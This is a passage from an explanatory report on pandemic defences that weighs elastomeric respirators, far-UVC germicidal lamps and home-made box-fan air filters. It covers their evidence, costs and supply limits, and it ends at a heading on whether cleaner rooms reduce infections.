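Higher resistance can also increase leakage. Air takes two paths into a mask, through the filter and through any gap at the edge, and the same pressure drives both. If their resistances are R_f and R_g, the share that leaks is roughly

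leak share = R_f / (R_f + R_g)

If 1% of the air leaks past the filter, doubling the filter's resistance raises the leak to about 2% and lowers the best possible protection factor from about 100 to 50. Doubling the filter's area reverses this, because air then passes through each part half as fast. But bigger filters are heavier, use more fabric and block more of the wearer's view.

Contrary to RAND's assumption, a mask may leak more when the wearer breathes out than when they breathe in, because the pressure of the exhaled breath tends to lift it off the face. A laboratory could test this by putting valveless elastomeric respirators on the dummy head that Myers and colleagues used, or preferably on people.

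Carbon dioxide seems to be less of an obstacle. *Carbon dioxide increases with face masks but remains below short-term NIOSH limits* reports average levels of 2.6% inside a KN95 (a Chinese disposable similar to the N95), 2.4% inside a respirator with a valve and 0.59% inside a powered respirator. All three exceeded NIOSH's recommended eight-hour limit of 0.5%, but none exceeded its 15-minute limit. The valve made no significant difference, so removing it might burden the wearer more through effort and moisture than through carbon dioxide.

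### Speech, comfort and cleaning

Elastomeric respirators muffle speech. In a 2010 test, listeners understood 72% of what people said through one, compared with 85% on average for surgical masks, N95s and powered respirators, and 89% with no mask. Greenawald and colleagues also describe a 2013 test in which elastomerics did worse than N95s but passed the 70% threshold that NIOSH uses for some full-face masks. NIOSH has no speech requirement for half masks. Designers can add a voice amplifier or a thin membrane that carries sound, but either one adds a part that might leak or break.

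Wearers also complain about skin irritation, moisture and the effort of breathing. Yet about half of the health workers in a large 2021 survey preferred elastomeric or powered respirators to N95s. People seem to accept more discomfort when the danger is greater, so discomfort may limit everyday use more than use in a lethal pandemic.

Problems with cleaning come partly from the respirator's design and partly from the instructions. In one study, health workers made several errors when they followed the manufacturer's instructions for disinfecting facepieces and none when they followed a simpler procedure. In another, only 9% of users regularly washed the mask with soap and water as the manufacturer recommended. Soaking in detergent and then disinfecting reliably removed viruses, but disinfectant wipes alone did not.

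Engineers cleaned five mask models 150 times, equivalent to roughly five months of daily washing, and found almost no loss of performance. One breathing-resistance test failed, possibly because the dummy head was the wrong size. Filters are more delicate, and users can wipe them down only if a hard case encloses them. A cased filter needs more moulding than a bare disc, but the extra moulding is probably worth it.

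Incompatible filters are also a problem for long-term storage. Filters expire sooner than facepieces, so the owner has to buy at least one new set from the same company, which may no longer exist. Arburg's mask instead uses a standard medical connector. If respirator makers agreed on a standard connector, governments could store facepieces and buy filters from any company that makes them.

### Could one cost less than $10?

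Advocates say that some overseas manufacturers already claim to make elastomerics for under $5. A 2015 estimate by the US Department of Veterans Affairs seems to support a similar price, at $74,000 to $127,000 for 10,612 elastomerics, or $7 to $12 each. But these may not be purchase prices, because the department's comparison with N95s implies that an N95 costs 8 to 16 cents, which is far too low.

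The rough estimate below bases the output rate and mould life on Arburg's figures over 90 days. Every price, weight and assembly time is an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per respirator |
|---|---|---|
| Silicone | 80 grams at $12 a kilogram | $0.96 |
| Moulding | 180 facepieces an hour at $80 an hour | $0.45 |
| Share of the mould | $150,000 over 386,000 facepieces | $0.39 |
| Two filters | Housings and fabric | $0.50 |
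| Straps and small parts | | $0.50 |
| Assembly, inspection and packing | 3 minutes at $30 an hour | $1.50 |
| Total | | $4.30 |

On these assumptions, a factory could make a respirator for under $5, but the selling price would have to be higher because that figure leaves out rejects, approval, shipping and profit. A price of around $10 looks achievable for a very large order. At that price, 40 million respirators would cost $400 million instead of about $1 billion.

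Reaching $5 would require a different product or factory. Assembly is the largest cost, and an inventor argued in a presentation to the National Academies that new mask companies survive by cutting costs, which depends on automation. Using one filter instead of two would save parts. A rubbery plastic that runs on ordinary moulding machines might also help, but such plastics tend to lose their shape under pressure, which is a serious fault in a respirator that may be stored in a box for ten years.

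The buyer would also want proof that the respirators work. Many imported disposables failed NIOSH's tests in 2020, so the buyer couldn't assume that a cheap respirator from an unknown factory would protect its wearer. A convincing test programme would cover filters from many batches, fit on a wide range of faces, and samples aged by heat and humidity. If that cost $1 million, it would add less than 3 cents to the cost of each respirator when spread over 40 million of them, but $100 when spread over 10,000.

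The size of the order therefore matters at least as much as the design. *Speedrun* (Buhl, 2023), a study based on about 15 hours of work, estimates that developing a cheaper, easier protective suit would cost $10 million to $50 million. It also quotes Aman Patel, who works on markets for protective equipment and was 80 to 90% confident that weak demand was the main barrier, reasoning that companies would develop better products if people wanted them. Spread over 40 million respirators, even $30 million of development would add only 75 cents to each, but a manufacturer selling a few thousand a day has little reason to spend that much.

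### Respirators from household materials

If factories can't deliver in time, people could avoid the wait for silicone moulds by starting with facepieces that already exist. Full-face snorkel masks have a soft seal and a hard window, and in 2020 several groups attached filters to them. *Modified full-face snorkel masks as reusable personal protective equipment for hospital personnel* describes a test on a dummy head with a simulated lung, in which carbon dioxide reached 1 to 2%, similar to published values for elastomeric half masks. The evidence on breathing effort is much weaker because it comes from one of the researchers, who tried the mask and found it about as hard to breathe through as an N95.

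OpenAeros' *Open Aeros Respirator Prototyping Process* gives instructions for casting a new facepiece with a 3D-printed mould and silicone that sets at room temperature. The method is meant for trying out designs, and designers could use it to check a shape before making a steel mould, but it would be far too slow for mass production. If each casting took four hours to set, one mould would make six facepieces a day, and matching the 444,000 a day above would take about 74,000 moulds. The method could still help a town or hospital that had the silicone.

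A powered respirator tolerates a worse seal. Based on the PanFab team's tests, ordinary vacuum-cleaner filters would allow a protection factor of about 10,000 against salt particles, but possibly only 125 against oil droplets. The complete respirator would protect less well if the hose or filter mount leaked on the fan's suction side.

By the end of 2027, biosecurity funders would like to have instructions that untrained people can follow, using items found in more than 80% of US homes, to achieve a 1,000-fold reduction in particles for at least four hours. Checking the result at home would be difficult, because particle counters typically cost thousands of dollars. The bitter spray used in fit tests is much cheaper, but passing that test indicates a protection factor of only about 100.

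## Does far-UVC work, and what limits the supply of lamps?

Far-UVC lamps inactivate airborne microbes quickly in room tests, but there is still little evidence on how many infections they prevent. If a pandemic started soon, the shortage of lamps would be a bigger problem. Each lamp gives out roughly a tenth of a watt of useful light and costs hundreds of dollars, and treating every critical workplace in the United States would take millions of them. A better light source could ease the shortage, so new engineering may improve lamps more than respirators.

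### Why 222 nanometres spares the skin

The older 254-nanometre lamps work mainly by damaging a microbe's genes directly, but at 222 nanometres proteins seem to matter more. Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, cite evidence going back to the 1960s that viruses lose infectivity much faster at these wavelengths than absorption by their genetic material can explain. One proposed explanation is that viral proteins absorb the light and pass the energy to the RNA or DNA beside them, which then breaks or bonds to the protein.

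Proteins absorb far-UVC light, so it stops in the dead outer layer of skin and at the surface of the eye. A virus is far smaller than a human cell, so the light can pass through it.

The same shielding may protect some microbes. People breathe out viruses in droplets of saliva and mucus, which contain a lot of protein. This protein could make far-UVC light less effective than laboratory tests suggest, according to *Solid-State Far-UVC Emission* (Götting and Belenky, 2024), a report on a workshop of 25 scientists, industry experts and funders.

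Microbes also differ in how much far-UVC light they can survive. According to *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens*, low doses inactivate respiratory viruses that have a fatty outer envelope, such as influenza and coronaviruses. Fungi, many bacteria and especially bacterial spores need much higher doses. Far-UVC is therefore less pathogen-agnostic than a filter, and a lamp that easily inactivates influenza might do little against a hardy microbe in dust.

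### From a dose of light to air changes

Engineers measure the intensity of germicidal light in microwatts (millionths of a watt) per square centimetre. The dose is intensity multiplied by time, usually in millijoules per square centimetre. The simplest model of inactivation is

surviving fraction = exp(−k × dose)

where k is the microbe's sensitivity. If one dose leaves a tenth of the microbes alive, two doses leave a hundredth.

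In a well-mixed room, the light inactivates microbes at a constant rate, just as ventilation removes them at a constant rate. With k in square centimetres per millijoule and the average intensity in microwatts per square centimetre, the conversion is

eACH = 3.6 × k × average intensity

Buonanno and colleagues give values of k for three airborne viruses, which they measured in a small laboratory chamber.

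| Virus | k | eACH at 1 microwatt per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza A (H1N1) | 20.1 | 72 |
| Coronavirus OC43, a cause of colds | 12.4 | 45 |
| Murine norovirus, which infects mice | 2.36 | 8.5 |

In the earlier example room, with 2 air changes an hour, the concentration settled at 6 infectious particles per cubic metre. If the virus is as sensitive to far-UVC as OC43 and the light averages 1 microwatt per square centimetre, total removal rises to the equivalent of about 47 air changes an hour, and the concentration falls 23-fold, to 0.26. If the virus is as resistant as murine norovirus, the concentration falls only fivefold.

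The single value of k is a simplification, because part of each virus population is more resistant to the light. For influenza, about 6% of the virus had a k of only 2.3. This resistant fraction makes up a growing share of the virus remaining in the air, and in the example room it reduces the lamps' contribution from 72 eACH to about 52.

### Tests in full-sized rooms

*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known test. The researchers continuously released the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* into a sealed 32-cubic-metre chamber at the University of Leeds, ventilated at 3 air changes an hour. Once the concentration was steady, they took ten air samples over 50 minutes, switched on one or five ceiling lamps, and sampled for another 50 minutes. They repeated this at three levels of brightness.

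| Brightness | Lamps on | Fall in live airborne bacteria | eACH added by the lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 98.4% | 184 |
| High | 1 | 93.7% | about 45 |
| Medium | 5 | 92.0% | 35 |
| Medium | 1 | 65.9% | about 6 |
| Low | 5 | 28.7% | about 1 |
| Low | 1 | 12.8% | no clear effect |

The figure advocates usually quote, 184 eACH, is uncertain, with a range of 128 to 322, because when so few bacteria survive, a small counting error changes the result a lot. But even the medium setting did better than a portable air cleaner, which would add roughly 6 to 16 eACH in a chamber of that size. The result may also understate the effect on the viruses that matter most, because *S. aureus* is more resistant to far-UVC than influenza or human coronaviruses are.

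Buonanno and colleagues tested far-UVC in a room that people were using, without releasing microbes on purpose. In the room, at Columbia University, staff empty the bedding from mouse cages, which releases murine norovirus into the air. The virus doesn't infect humans. The researchers turned on four ceiling lamps in alternate weeks over four months. The lamps cut infectious airborne virus by 99.8%, or 412-fold (95% confidence interval 98.2 to 99.9%). This estimate is based on 12 samples with the lamps on and 8 with them off.

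Both results are better than the laboratory values of k imply. Adding 184 eACH in the Leeds chamber would have required light averaging about 42 microwatts per square centimetre, but Eadie and colleagues measured averages of only 2 to 3 at desk and head height. The mouse room already had 36 air changes an hour, so the standard formula implies that the lamps added an implausible 14,800 eACH. If the air mixed badly, the figure falls to about 1,480, but that would still require far more light than the team measured anywhere in the room.

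The Leeds results don't scale as the formula predicts, either. Dimming the lamps tenfold, from medium to low, cut their effect about thirtyfold. Going from medium to high raised the average light at least fifteenfold but the effect only about fivefold.

Buonanno and colleagues suggest several explanations. Particles may tumble in a real room, exposing every side to the light, or the droplets may differ from those in the laboratory. In the mouse room, light may also have reached virus that the sampler had already caught. Until the cause is known, planners should probably use the laboratory values, which imply that the lamps are much less effective.

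The discrepancy matters most for people talking face to face. Suppose breath takes two seconds to travel from one person to another. At 5 microwatts per square centimetre, close to the US guideline limit for eyes, any coronavirus in the breath receives a dose of 0.01 millijoules per square centimetre. With the laboratory k, 88% of the virus survives, so the lamp gives little protection at close range. If viruses in real rooms are 15 times as sensitive, only about 16% survives. Götting and Belenky list short-range protection as a potential advantage of far-UVC over older lamps, but it depends on this higher sensitivity, which nobody has explained.

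### Trials that counted infections

Most trials of whether ultraviolet light reduces infections have used 254-nanometre lamps, which shine across the upper part of a room, above people's heads. In 1942, Wells and colleagues reported that measles and mumps spread less in classrooms with such lamps. Eadie and colleagues describe an experiment on tuberculosis wards, where 35% of guinea pigs exposed to untreated air from the patients became infected, compared with 9.5% when the lamps were on. Scientific American's *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses* reports that schools and hospitals adopted the lamps widely after the early studies, then used them less as vaccines arrived.

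A recent randomised trial in Australian care homes was less encouraging. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports that residents had 3.81 respiratory infections per zone in each six-week cycle with upper-room lamps on in common areas, compared with 4.17 with the lamps off. That is 9% fewer, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. They afterwards devised a secondary analysis that pooled all the cycles and found 0.32 fewer infections a week. Shoubridge and Rogers stress this second result and call the reduction significant in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (2026). The first result deserves more weight, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can find an effect by luck.

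Differences in exposure may also explain much of the gap. The guinea pigs breathed only air from the ward, while the residents spent time in bedrooms without lamps and had close contact with staff. If only a fifth of infections happen in rooms with lamps, even perfect lamps can't prevent more than a fifth of infections.

The main result on far-UVC so far comes from a six-month trial in care homes, reported in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* in June 2026. In 94,235 resident-days, residents had 690 infections that led to hospital contact. Homes with far-UVC had fewer of these infections, and the difference was larger among residents over 85. But the researchers did not assign homes at random, so the homes may have differed in other ways. Homes with lamps only in common rooms also did better than homes with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms, the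 opposite of what one would expect if the lamps were responsible. The researchers present the result as grounds for a larger randomised trial.

*Far UVC light devices in long term care facilities to reduce infections*, a Veeva registry entry, describes a trial with a stronger design. The trial randomly assigns "neighbourhoods" of 18 to 36 residents in three care facilities to have either far-UVC lamps or identical-looking placebo lamps in common areas. It may have too few residents to detect a moderate benefit. If infections were independent of each other, a trial would need roughly 350 infections in the placebo group and 280 in the treated group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Because infections come in outbreaks, the number needed is higher.

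### How much light is safe?

Most installers use exposure limits published by two bodies. The international commission on non-ionising radiation, ICNIRP, sets a limit of 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours at 222 nanometres. The American conference of industrial hygienists, ACGIH, used the same limit but now allows 160 for eyes and 479 for skin, according to *Efficacy of continuous UV-C222 exposure of Candida auris, methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus*. The table converts each limit to a constant intensity, then to the eACH it would allow against coronavirus OC43 if the light were perfectly even.

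| Limit | Dose over 8 hours | Constant intensity | eACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNIRP | 23 | 0.8 | 36 |
| ACGIH, eyes | 160 | 5.6 | 250 |
| ACGIH, skin | 479 | 16.6 | 740 |

Even the strictest exposure limit allows a large benefit, but lamps don't light a room evenly, and a person directly under one receives much more than the average. At the setting that gave 184 eACH in Leeds, someone 1.7 metres tall who stood under a lamp for eight hours would receive 415 millijoules per square centimetre, while the average at that height was 78. The higher dose is within the ACGIH limit for skin but more than twice the limit for eyes. Eadie and colleagues argue that installers should use the average dose a person receives while moving about, which would allow brighter lamps.

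Another solution is to use more and weaker lamps. Götting and Belenky compare two identical rooms with about the same average light. The room with six lamps has hot spots that exceed the eye limit, but the room with twelve lamps that spread their light more widely doesn't. The building needs extra fixtures, so safe light costs more.

Short-term safety data are fairly reassuring if the lamp has a good filter. Miller, Eadie and colleagues, in *Far-UVC*, discuss a 2015 study in which krypton chloride lamps could redden skin. Without a filter, 10 to 20% of such a lamp's output falls outside the far-UVC band, including longer wavelengths that reach living cells. When a filter removes this output, volunteers have tolerated very high doses without skin damage, and Götting and Belenky report the same for animals after long exposure. There is less research on eyes. Kousha, O'Mahoney and colleagues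 (2023), in *222 nm Far‐UVC from filtered Krypton‐Chloride excimer lamps*, installed ceiling lamps in a simulated office and found no significant discomfort in questionnaires that people answered straight afterwards and again some days later.

None of this evidence can show what happens to people who spend decades under the lamps, or rule out a rare problem in children or people with damaged skin or eyes. The lamps might also harm the bacteria that normally live on skin, but Welch, in *Far-UVC light for reducing microbial bioburden in cleanrooms*, expects any such effect to be minor compared with that of normal washing. In a pandemic that killed a large share of the people it infected, the risk from a few months of exposure would be easy to accept. The uncertainty matters much more for a government that wants lamps in every school before a pandemic.

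### Ozone and what it turns into

Light below 242 nanometres splits oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms join other oxygen molecules to form ozone, which irritates the lungs. Ozone also reacts with vapours from cleaning products, paint and people's skin to form fine particles. Götting and Belenky note that lamps within the ACGIH limits keep ozone below workplace limits, but they think this chemistry might restrict far-UVC more than skin and eye safety do.

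Ventilation makes a large difference. If lamps add ozone at a rate G (in concentration per hour), outdoor air replaces the room's air at a rate a, and ozone disappears on walls, furniture and people at a rate d, the lamps' contribution settles at

ozone from lamps = G / (a + d)

*Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in a small conference room with 1.3 air changes an hour. If d, the rate at which ozone is lost other than by ventilation, is about 3 per hour, raising the ventilation of such a room to 6 air changes an hour would roughly halve the ozone from the lamps. But outdoor air also contains ozone, so opening a window on a smoggy day could raise the total indoors.

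Buonanno and colleagues saw no rise in ozone or particles in the mouse room, but they point out that this is expected with 36 air changes an hour. Pollution from the lamps builds up most in poorly ventilated rooms, such as stuffy offices, where the lamps also help most. Activated carbon removes ozone, and *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?* calls for cheap lamps with a scrubber attached. The scrubber would add a fan and a part that needs replacing.

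Dustin Poppendieck, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, weighs the risk of infection against the chemical risk from the lamps, a balance that depends on how many people are in the room and how much disease is circulating. *UVC biological vs chemical risk tradeoffs* summarises a talk in which Poppendieck said far-UVC would probably be useful in some places but was not "a uniform magic bullet". By this reasoning, building owners could install lamps now and keep them off or dim until an outbreak. That would avoid most of the ozone, but somebody would have to notice the outbreak in time to turn the lamps up.

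### Inside a krypton chloride lamp

A krypton chloride lamp is a sealed tube of gas. A high-voltage discharge makes krypton and chlorine atoms pair up for an instant, and each pair gives off light at 222 nanometres as it falls apart. The lamp needs three other main parts:

- The power supply produces the high voltage. It is hard to make efficient, and it can interfere with other electronics.
- The filter, a stack of thin quartz and hafnium oxide layers on a window, blocks the harmful longer wavelengths. It accounts for a significant part of the price and works less well for light that hits it at a steep angle.
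- A diffuser or reflector spreads the light, which otherwise leaves in a fairly narrow cone.

Only about 1% of a lamp's electricity becomes far-UVC, so a lamp that emits a tenth of a watt draws around 10 watts. The tube lasts about 10,000 hours, or 14 months of continuous use.

The Japanese company Ushio makes the leading light source, which other companies build into their own fixtures. *Ceiling-mounted far-UVC fixtures reduce the surface bioburden in occupied clinical areas* tested a fixture from one of these companies, the Danish firm UV Medico, in a hospital waiting area. Götting and Belenky put the price of fixtures with Ushio's emitter at $500 to $2,000 in 2024. Cheaper brands have appeared since. A commenter on *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, pricing lamps for Nigeria, found that a lamp from the newer company Aerolamp cost a fifth as much as a high-quality Ushio-based lamp,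 but still about nine times the country's monthly minimum wage.

Manufacturers don't seem to publish how many lamps they make each year. Götting and Belenky write that nobody produced the lamps at scale in 2024. They expect mass production to cut the price by up to a factor of ten, but not much below $100.

### How many lamps would critical workplaces need?

UV Medico's fixture produces 13.7 microwatts per square centimetre at a distance of one metre, within a 60-degree cone. If the light is equally strong across the cone, its total output is about 115 milliwatts. If each lamp emits 100 milliwatts and all of that light travels from ceiling to floor, one lamp for every 10 square metres gives an average of 1 microwatt per square centimetre.

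With a 3-metre ceiling and a virus like OC43, each lamp is then equivalent to supplying about 1,300 cubic metres of clean air an hour. In *You Can Just Buy Far-UVC*, a founder of Aerolamp gives a similar estimate of about 1,700 cubic metres an hour against influenza and COVID-19. The 1,300 figure is also close to what RAND expects from one of its home-made filter units.

Critical workplaces cover 1.6 billion square metres at RAND's figure of 100 square metres per worker, or 320 million at 20 square metres per worker. The table shows how many lamps it would take to treat each area.

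| Target | Lamps for 320 million m² | Lamps for 1.6 billion m² |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 eACH (RAND's target) | 1.8 million | 9 million |
| 25 eACH (if masks leak more than RAND assumes) | 18 million | 90 million |
| 5 microwatts per square centimetre (near the ACGIH eye limit) | 160 million | 800 million |

At $500 each, 9 million lamps would cost $4.5 billion, compared with $500 million to $1 billion for RAND's filter units. The count of 9 million is optimistic because it assumes each lamp covers 180 square metres, and most rooms are smaller. If the average room were 50 square metres and had one lamp, covering the larger area would take 32 million lamps. For a virus as hard to inactivate as murine norovirus, every number in the first two rows would be five times as high.

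To supply 9 million lamps in 90 days, factories would have to make 100,000 a day. An industry that has never produced at scale could hardly start at that rate. It is hard to say which part would run out first, but the filter is a plausible candidate because ordinary lighting doesn't use one. In an emergency, builders could aim unfiltered lamps across the upper part of a room, but they might as well use 254-nanometre lamps for that.

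Far-UVC light is too expensive to use at high intensity in most buildings. Götting and Belenky calculate that a 65-square-metre classroom needs 3.25 watts of far-UVC to reach roughly the ACGIH eye limit. If emitters cost $10 per milliwatt and last 10,000 hours, this costs about $11,000 a year. At $1 per milliwatt, which they think improved krypton chloride lamps could reach within about five years, it would cost $1,100 a year. An ideal emitter that cost 10 cents per milliwatt and lasted 25,000 hours would reduce this to $45 a year, but they think only a solid-state source could achieve that.

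### Light from a chip

Solid-state sources, like the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in household bulbs, make light in a solid material instead of a gas. Factories could make far-UVC versions by the million on wafers, and spreading many small ones across a ceiling would solve the problem of hot spots.

| Source | Share of electricity turned into far-UVC | Readiness | Main materials problem |
|---|---|---|---|
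| Krypton chloride lamp | About 1% | On sale | Costly filter |
| LED at 230–235 nanometres | 1–2% at best | Laboratory devices, and very weak products | Layers that carry the current also absorb the light |
| Frequency-doubled blue laser | 10% looks possible | Laboratory demonstrations | Converting the light without losing most of it |
| Electron beam on a glowing material | Potentially more than today's LEDs | Prototypes | The beam wears out some materials |

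Far-UVC LEDs use aluminium gallium nitride, a relative of the material in blue LEDs. The more aluminium it contains, the shorter the wavelength, but the worse it conducts. Götting and Belenky divide the efficiency of one 233-nanometre LED into four steps. About 65% of the electrical energy survives the voltage losses, 25% of the charge reaches the layer that emits light, 45% of that charge produces light, and 10% of the light escapes from the chip:

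0.65 × 0.25 × 0.45 × 0.10 ≈ 0.7%

The last step, getting light out of the chip, has the most room for improvement. The usual top layer absorbs much of the far-UVC the chip produces. If a transparent replacement let 50% of the light escape, the device's overall efficiency would reach 3.7%, well above that of today's lamps. Boron nitride is one candidate because it transmits far-UVC and also helps deliver charge.

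Low efficiency also shortens an LED's life, because the wasted energy heats the chip. The company Silanna UV has reached 18 milliwatts from a 236-nanometre LED in the laboratory, but it tuned the versions it sells to last longer, and they emit less than 1 milliwatt. It would take more than 100 of them to replace one krypton chloride lamp. Their light also has a slightly longer wavelength than the lamp's, for which there are fewer safety data and stricter exposure limits.

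Frequency doubling passes blue laser light through a crystal that combines pairs of photons into single photons with twice the energy and half the wavelength, which turns 450 nanometres into 225. Blue lasers already convert more than half of their electricity into light, so a crystal that converted 20% of that light would give an overall efficiency of 10%. The output is so pure that it needs no filter.

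Early compact devices converted only 0.01% of their laser light to far-UVC. The usual crystal for this, barium borate, has converted 10 to 16%, but with powerful pulsed lasers that would be impractical on a ceiling. More recently, researchers sent a continuous blue laser through a tiny channel of silicon nitride and barium borate on a chip, but this produced too little far-UVC for them to report an efficiency. The laser and the crystal also have to stay at closely matched temperatures, because a small drift in wavelength stops the conversion.

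Electron-beam devices are closer to the market than either of these because they avoid the problem of getting current into the material, but they need a vacuum and high voltages. Götting and Belenky expect better chips to replace them within a decade. Welch describes far-UVC LEDs as "still on the horizon", and the far-UVC trials and hospital tests published in 2025 and 2026 used 222-nanometre lamps. A government that wants to equip buildings in the next year or two will therefore have to buy krypton chloride lamps.

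Some of the remaining work would suit AI systems. Götting and Belenky propose a systematic computer search for new light-emitting materials among the perovskites, a large family of crystals studied mostly for solar cells. They say it is "wildly uncertain" whether a suitable one exists. A search could produce candidates quickly, but someone would still have to grow the crystals and run devices made from them for thousands of hours to see whether they last.

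### Is far-UVC overrated?

The non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity thinks the world has neglected far-UVC. In *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, published in Works in Progress, Blueprint's research director, Richard Williamson, asks why hardly anyone uses a technology that performed so well in Leeds. The reason is mostly a lack of trust. Anybody can buy a lamp without a regulator's approval, but this means no regulator vouches for it. No company pays for a large trial, because the results would help its competitors as much as itself.

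Blueprint Biosecurity published a plan for testing far-UVC in March 2025. As in drug trials, researchers would first establish what doses real rooms need and how the light affects the human body and indoor air, then run randomised trials that count infections. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) describes the final version as a roadmap for officials, researchers and industry.

Some advisers to large donors have been more cautious. They agree that germicidal light is promising but doubt that far-UVC deserves so much more attention than upper-room lamps at 254 nanometres, which have been used for decades, cost less and raise fewer concerns about air pollution. They also fear that a rushed rollout could turn the public against all germicidal light. They advise funding whichever wavelength suits the building.

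Cost figures favour upper-room lamps for now. Götting and Belenky, who favour far-UVC, cite an estimate that upper-room lamps provide 24 to 100 eACH at about $14 per eACH, compared with $135 for ventilation. The estimate doesn't give a room size, so only the tenfold ratio is informative, but it shows that the older lamps already compete well with ventilation on cost. Their drawback is installation, because the ceiling has to be high enough to keep the beam above people's heads, air has to circulate up to it, and a badly aimed lamp can burn skin and eyes. Far-UVC avoids most of these problems, so it could go into many rooms where upper-room lamps can't.

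The sceptics are also right that the highest figures for equivalent air changes an hour (eACH) matter less than they seem to. In the Wells-Riley model, if an unprotected person has a 63% chance of infection in a room with 2 air changes an hour, adding 24 eACH cuts that to 7%, adding 45 cuts it to 4%, and adding 184 cuts it to 1%. Most of the benefit comes from the first lamp, so while lamps are scarce, putting one in each of four rooms will prevent more infections than putting four in a single room.

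The founder of Aerolamp, which sells far-UVC lamps, advises buying an air purifier before a lamp, because the purifier stirs the air, removes particles that the lamp's ozone creates, and has other health benefits.

Both sides want larger trials in real buildings. Eadie and colleagues expect these trials to take at least 12 months, so one started at the beginning of the next pandemic will finish too late to guide the first purchases.

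## What can air filters and disinfectant vapour add at short notice?

Almost anyone can build an air cleaner from a fan, some furnace filters and tape, so filtration could expand much faster than the supply of lamps. About 16 million home-made units would give every critical workplace in the United States the 2.5 eACH that RAND recommends, and the country probably has enough fans already. Disinfectant vapour from fog machines might provide several times as many eACH per room, but nobody has shown that people can safely breathe it for months. A pathogen that persists outdoors is a harder problem, because the air entering the building also has to be cleaned.

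### Flow matters as much as filter grade

Particles stick to any filter fibre they touch. Those larger than about a micrometre are too heavy to follow the air around a fibre, so they run into it. The smallest particles hit fibres because collisions with air molecules keep changing their direction. Particles of around 0.3 micrometres are the hardest to catch because both effects are weak at that size, which is why testers rate HEPA filters there. A single virus is smaller than that, but it usually travels inside a larger particle.

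Most home-made units use furnace filters of a grade called MERV 13. These catch less than 75% of particles between 0.3 and 1 micrometre and more than 90% of larger ones, according to Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025), in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*. A HEPA filter catches nearly all of them, but the difference matters less than it seems to, because the air in a room passes through the filter again and again. What counts is the clean air delivery rate (CADR):

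CADR = air flow × share of particles captured

A room's eACH is the hourly CADR divided by the room's volume. A room 15 feet square and 8 feet high holds 1,800 cubic feet, so a HEPA cleaner that moves 300 cubic feet a minute provides 300 × 60 / 1,800 = 10 eACH. A box fan that pushes 600 cubic feet a minute through filters that catch only 75% of particles has a CADR of 450, which provides 15 eACH in the same room.

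A denser filter also slows the fan, and the lost airflow can outweigh the improvement in capture. Even where a building's fans are powerful enough for denser filters, the benefit may be small. Lerner and colleagues cite a simulation of measles in schools in which MERV 13 filters in the ventilation system cut the risk of transmission by 28%, and HEPA filters cut it by 33%.

### Box fans and commercial cleaners

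The best-known home-made design is the Corsi-Rosenthal box, a cube with a fan on top and filters for sides. *DIY Air Cleaning* (2022), a one-page guide from the University of Connecticut, lists a 20-inch box fan, four MERV 13 filters, cardboard and duct tape, for less than $175. The builder cuts a cardboard ring for the top of the fan to stop air flowing back in at the corners.

The table uses the delivery rates and costs that Lerner and colleagues report. The eACH figures are for the 1,800-cubic-foot room.

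| Cleaner | CADR (cubic feet per minute) | eACH | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box fan, one filter | 150–250 | 5–8 | Under $50 |
| Box fan, two filters | About 400 | 13 | Under $100 |
| Box fan, four filters | About 450 | 15 | Under $100 |
| Box fan, five panels | 600–850 | 20–28 | Under $100 |
| Typical HEPA cleaner | 300 | 10 | Higher |

Tests in a room with realistic distances between people and ordinary ventilation give lower numbers. NIOSH's *The Effectiveness of DIY Air Filtration Units* tested box-fan units in a room with 2 air changes an hour, like a poorly ventilated classroom. The best arrangement cut exposure to aerosols by 73%. The same reduction in a well-mixed room would require about 5 extra eACH.

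Noise is the main drawback of box-fan air filters. The hobbyist magazine Make calls them the cheapest and quickest models to build, but warns that people switch them off because they are loud at full speed. Versions with several computer fans can move as much air more quietly. *A good way to build many air filters on the cheap* describes a simpler design, with one computer fan mounted on a cylindrical filter using a 3D-printed adapter. Computer-fan designs need more parts than box-fan models and some wiring, so they suit a workshop making hundreds better than a family making one.

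### Would fans or filters run out first?

RAND's estimate of 10 million units implies that each one delivers about 700 cubic feet a minute, which only the best five-panel boxes do. If each delivers 450 cubic feet a minute, the number needed rises to about 16 million. The same job would take about 24 million typical HEPA cleaners, each of which needs a motor, a moulded case and HEPA material.

US homes already contain about 100 million floor and window fans. Not all are the right shape, but employers could borrow or buy a good share of the 16 million from households, and factories would not have to make new motors for those.

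Filters look scarcer than fans. At four per box, 16 million boxes need 64 million filters. Roughly 100 million US homes have ducted heating or cooling, so if each replaces its filter twice a year, Americans buy about 200 million a year. At that rate, supplying the boxes would take about four months, and longer in practice because many household filters are of a lower grade. Many MERV 13 filters also rely on charged plastic fibre, some of it the melt-blown kind that mask makers would be trying to buy. A government that wanted to prepare cheaply could therefore store flat-packed filters and rely on fans people already own.

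Each set of filters lasts about six months, so replacements matter only in a long emergency, when a new material might help. CIDRAP's *Washable, light-chargeable air filter shows promise for masks and air purifiers* reports that researchers at Jilin University in China coated a polypropylene membrane so that light keeps it electrically charged. The membrane caught 99% of particles for a month and 95% for the next two, and rinsing it and putting it back in the light restored it. The researchers have not yet established whether it can be mass-produced.

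### Do cleaner rooms mean fewer infections?

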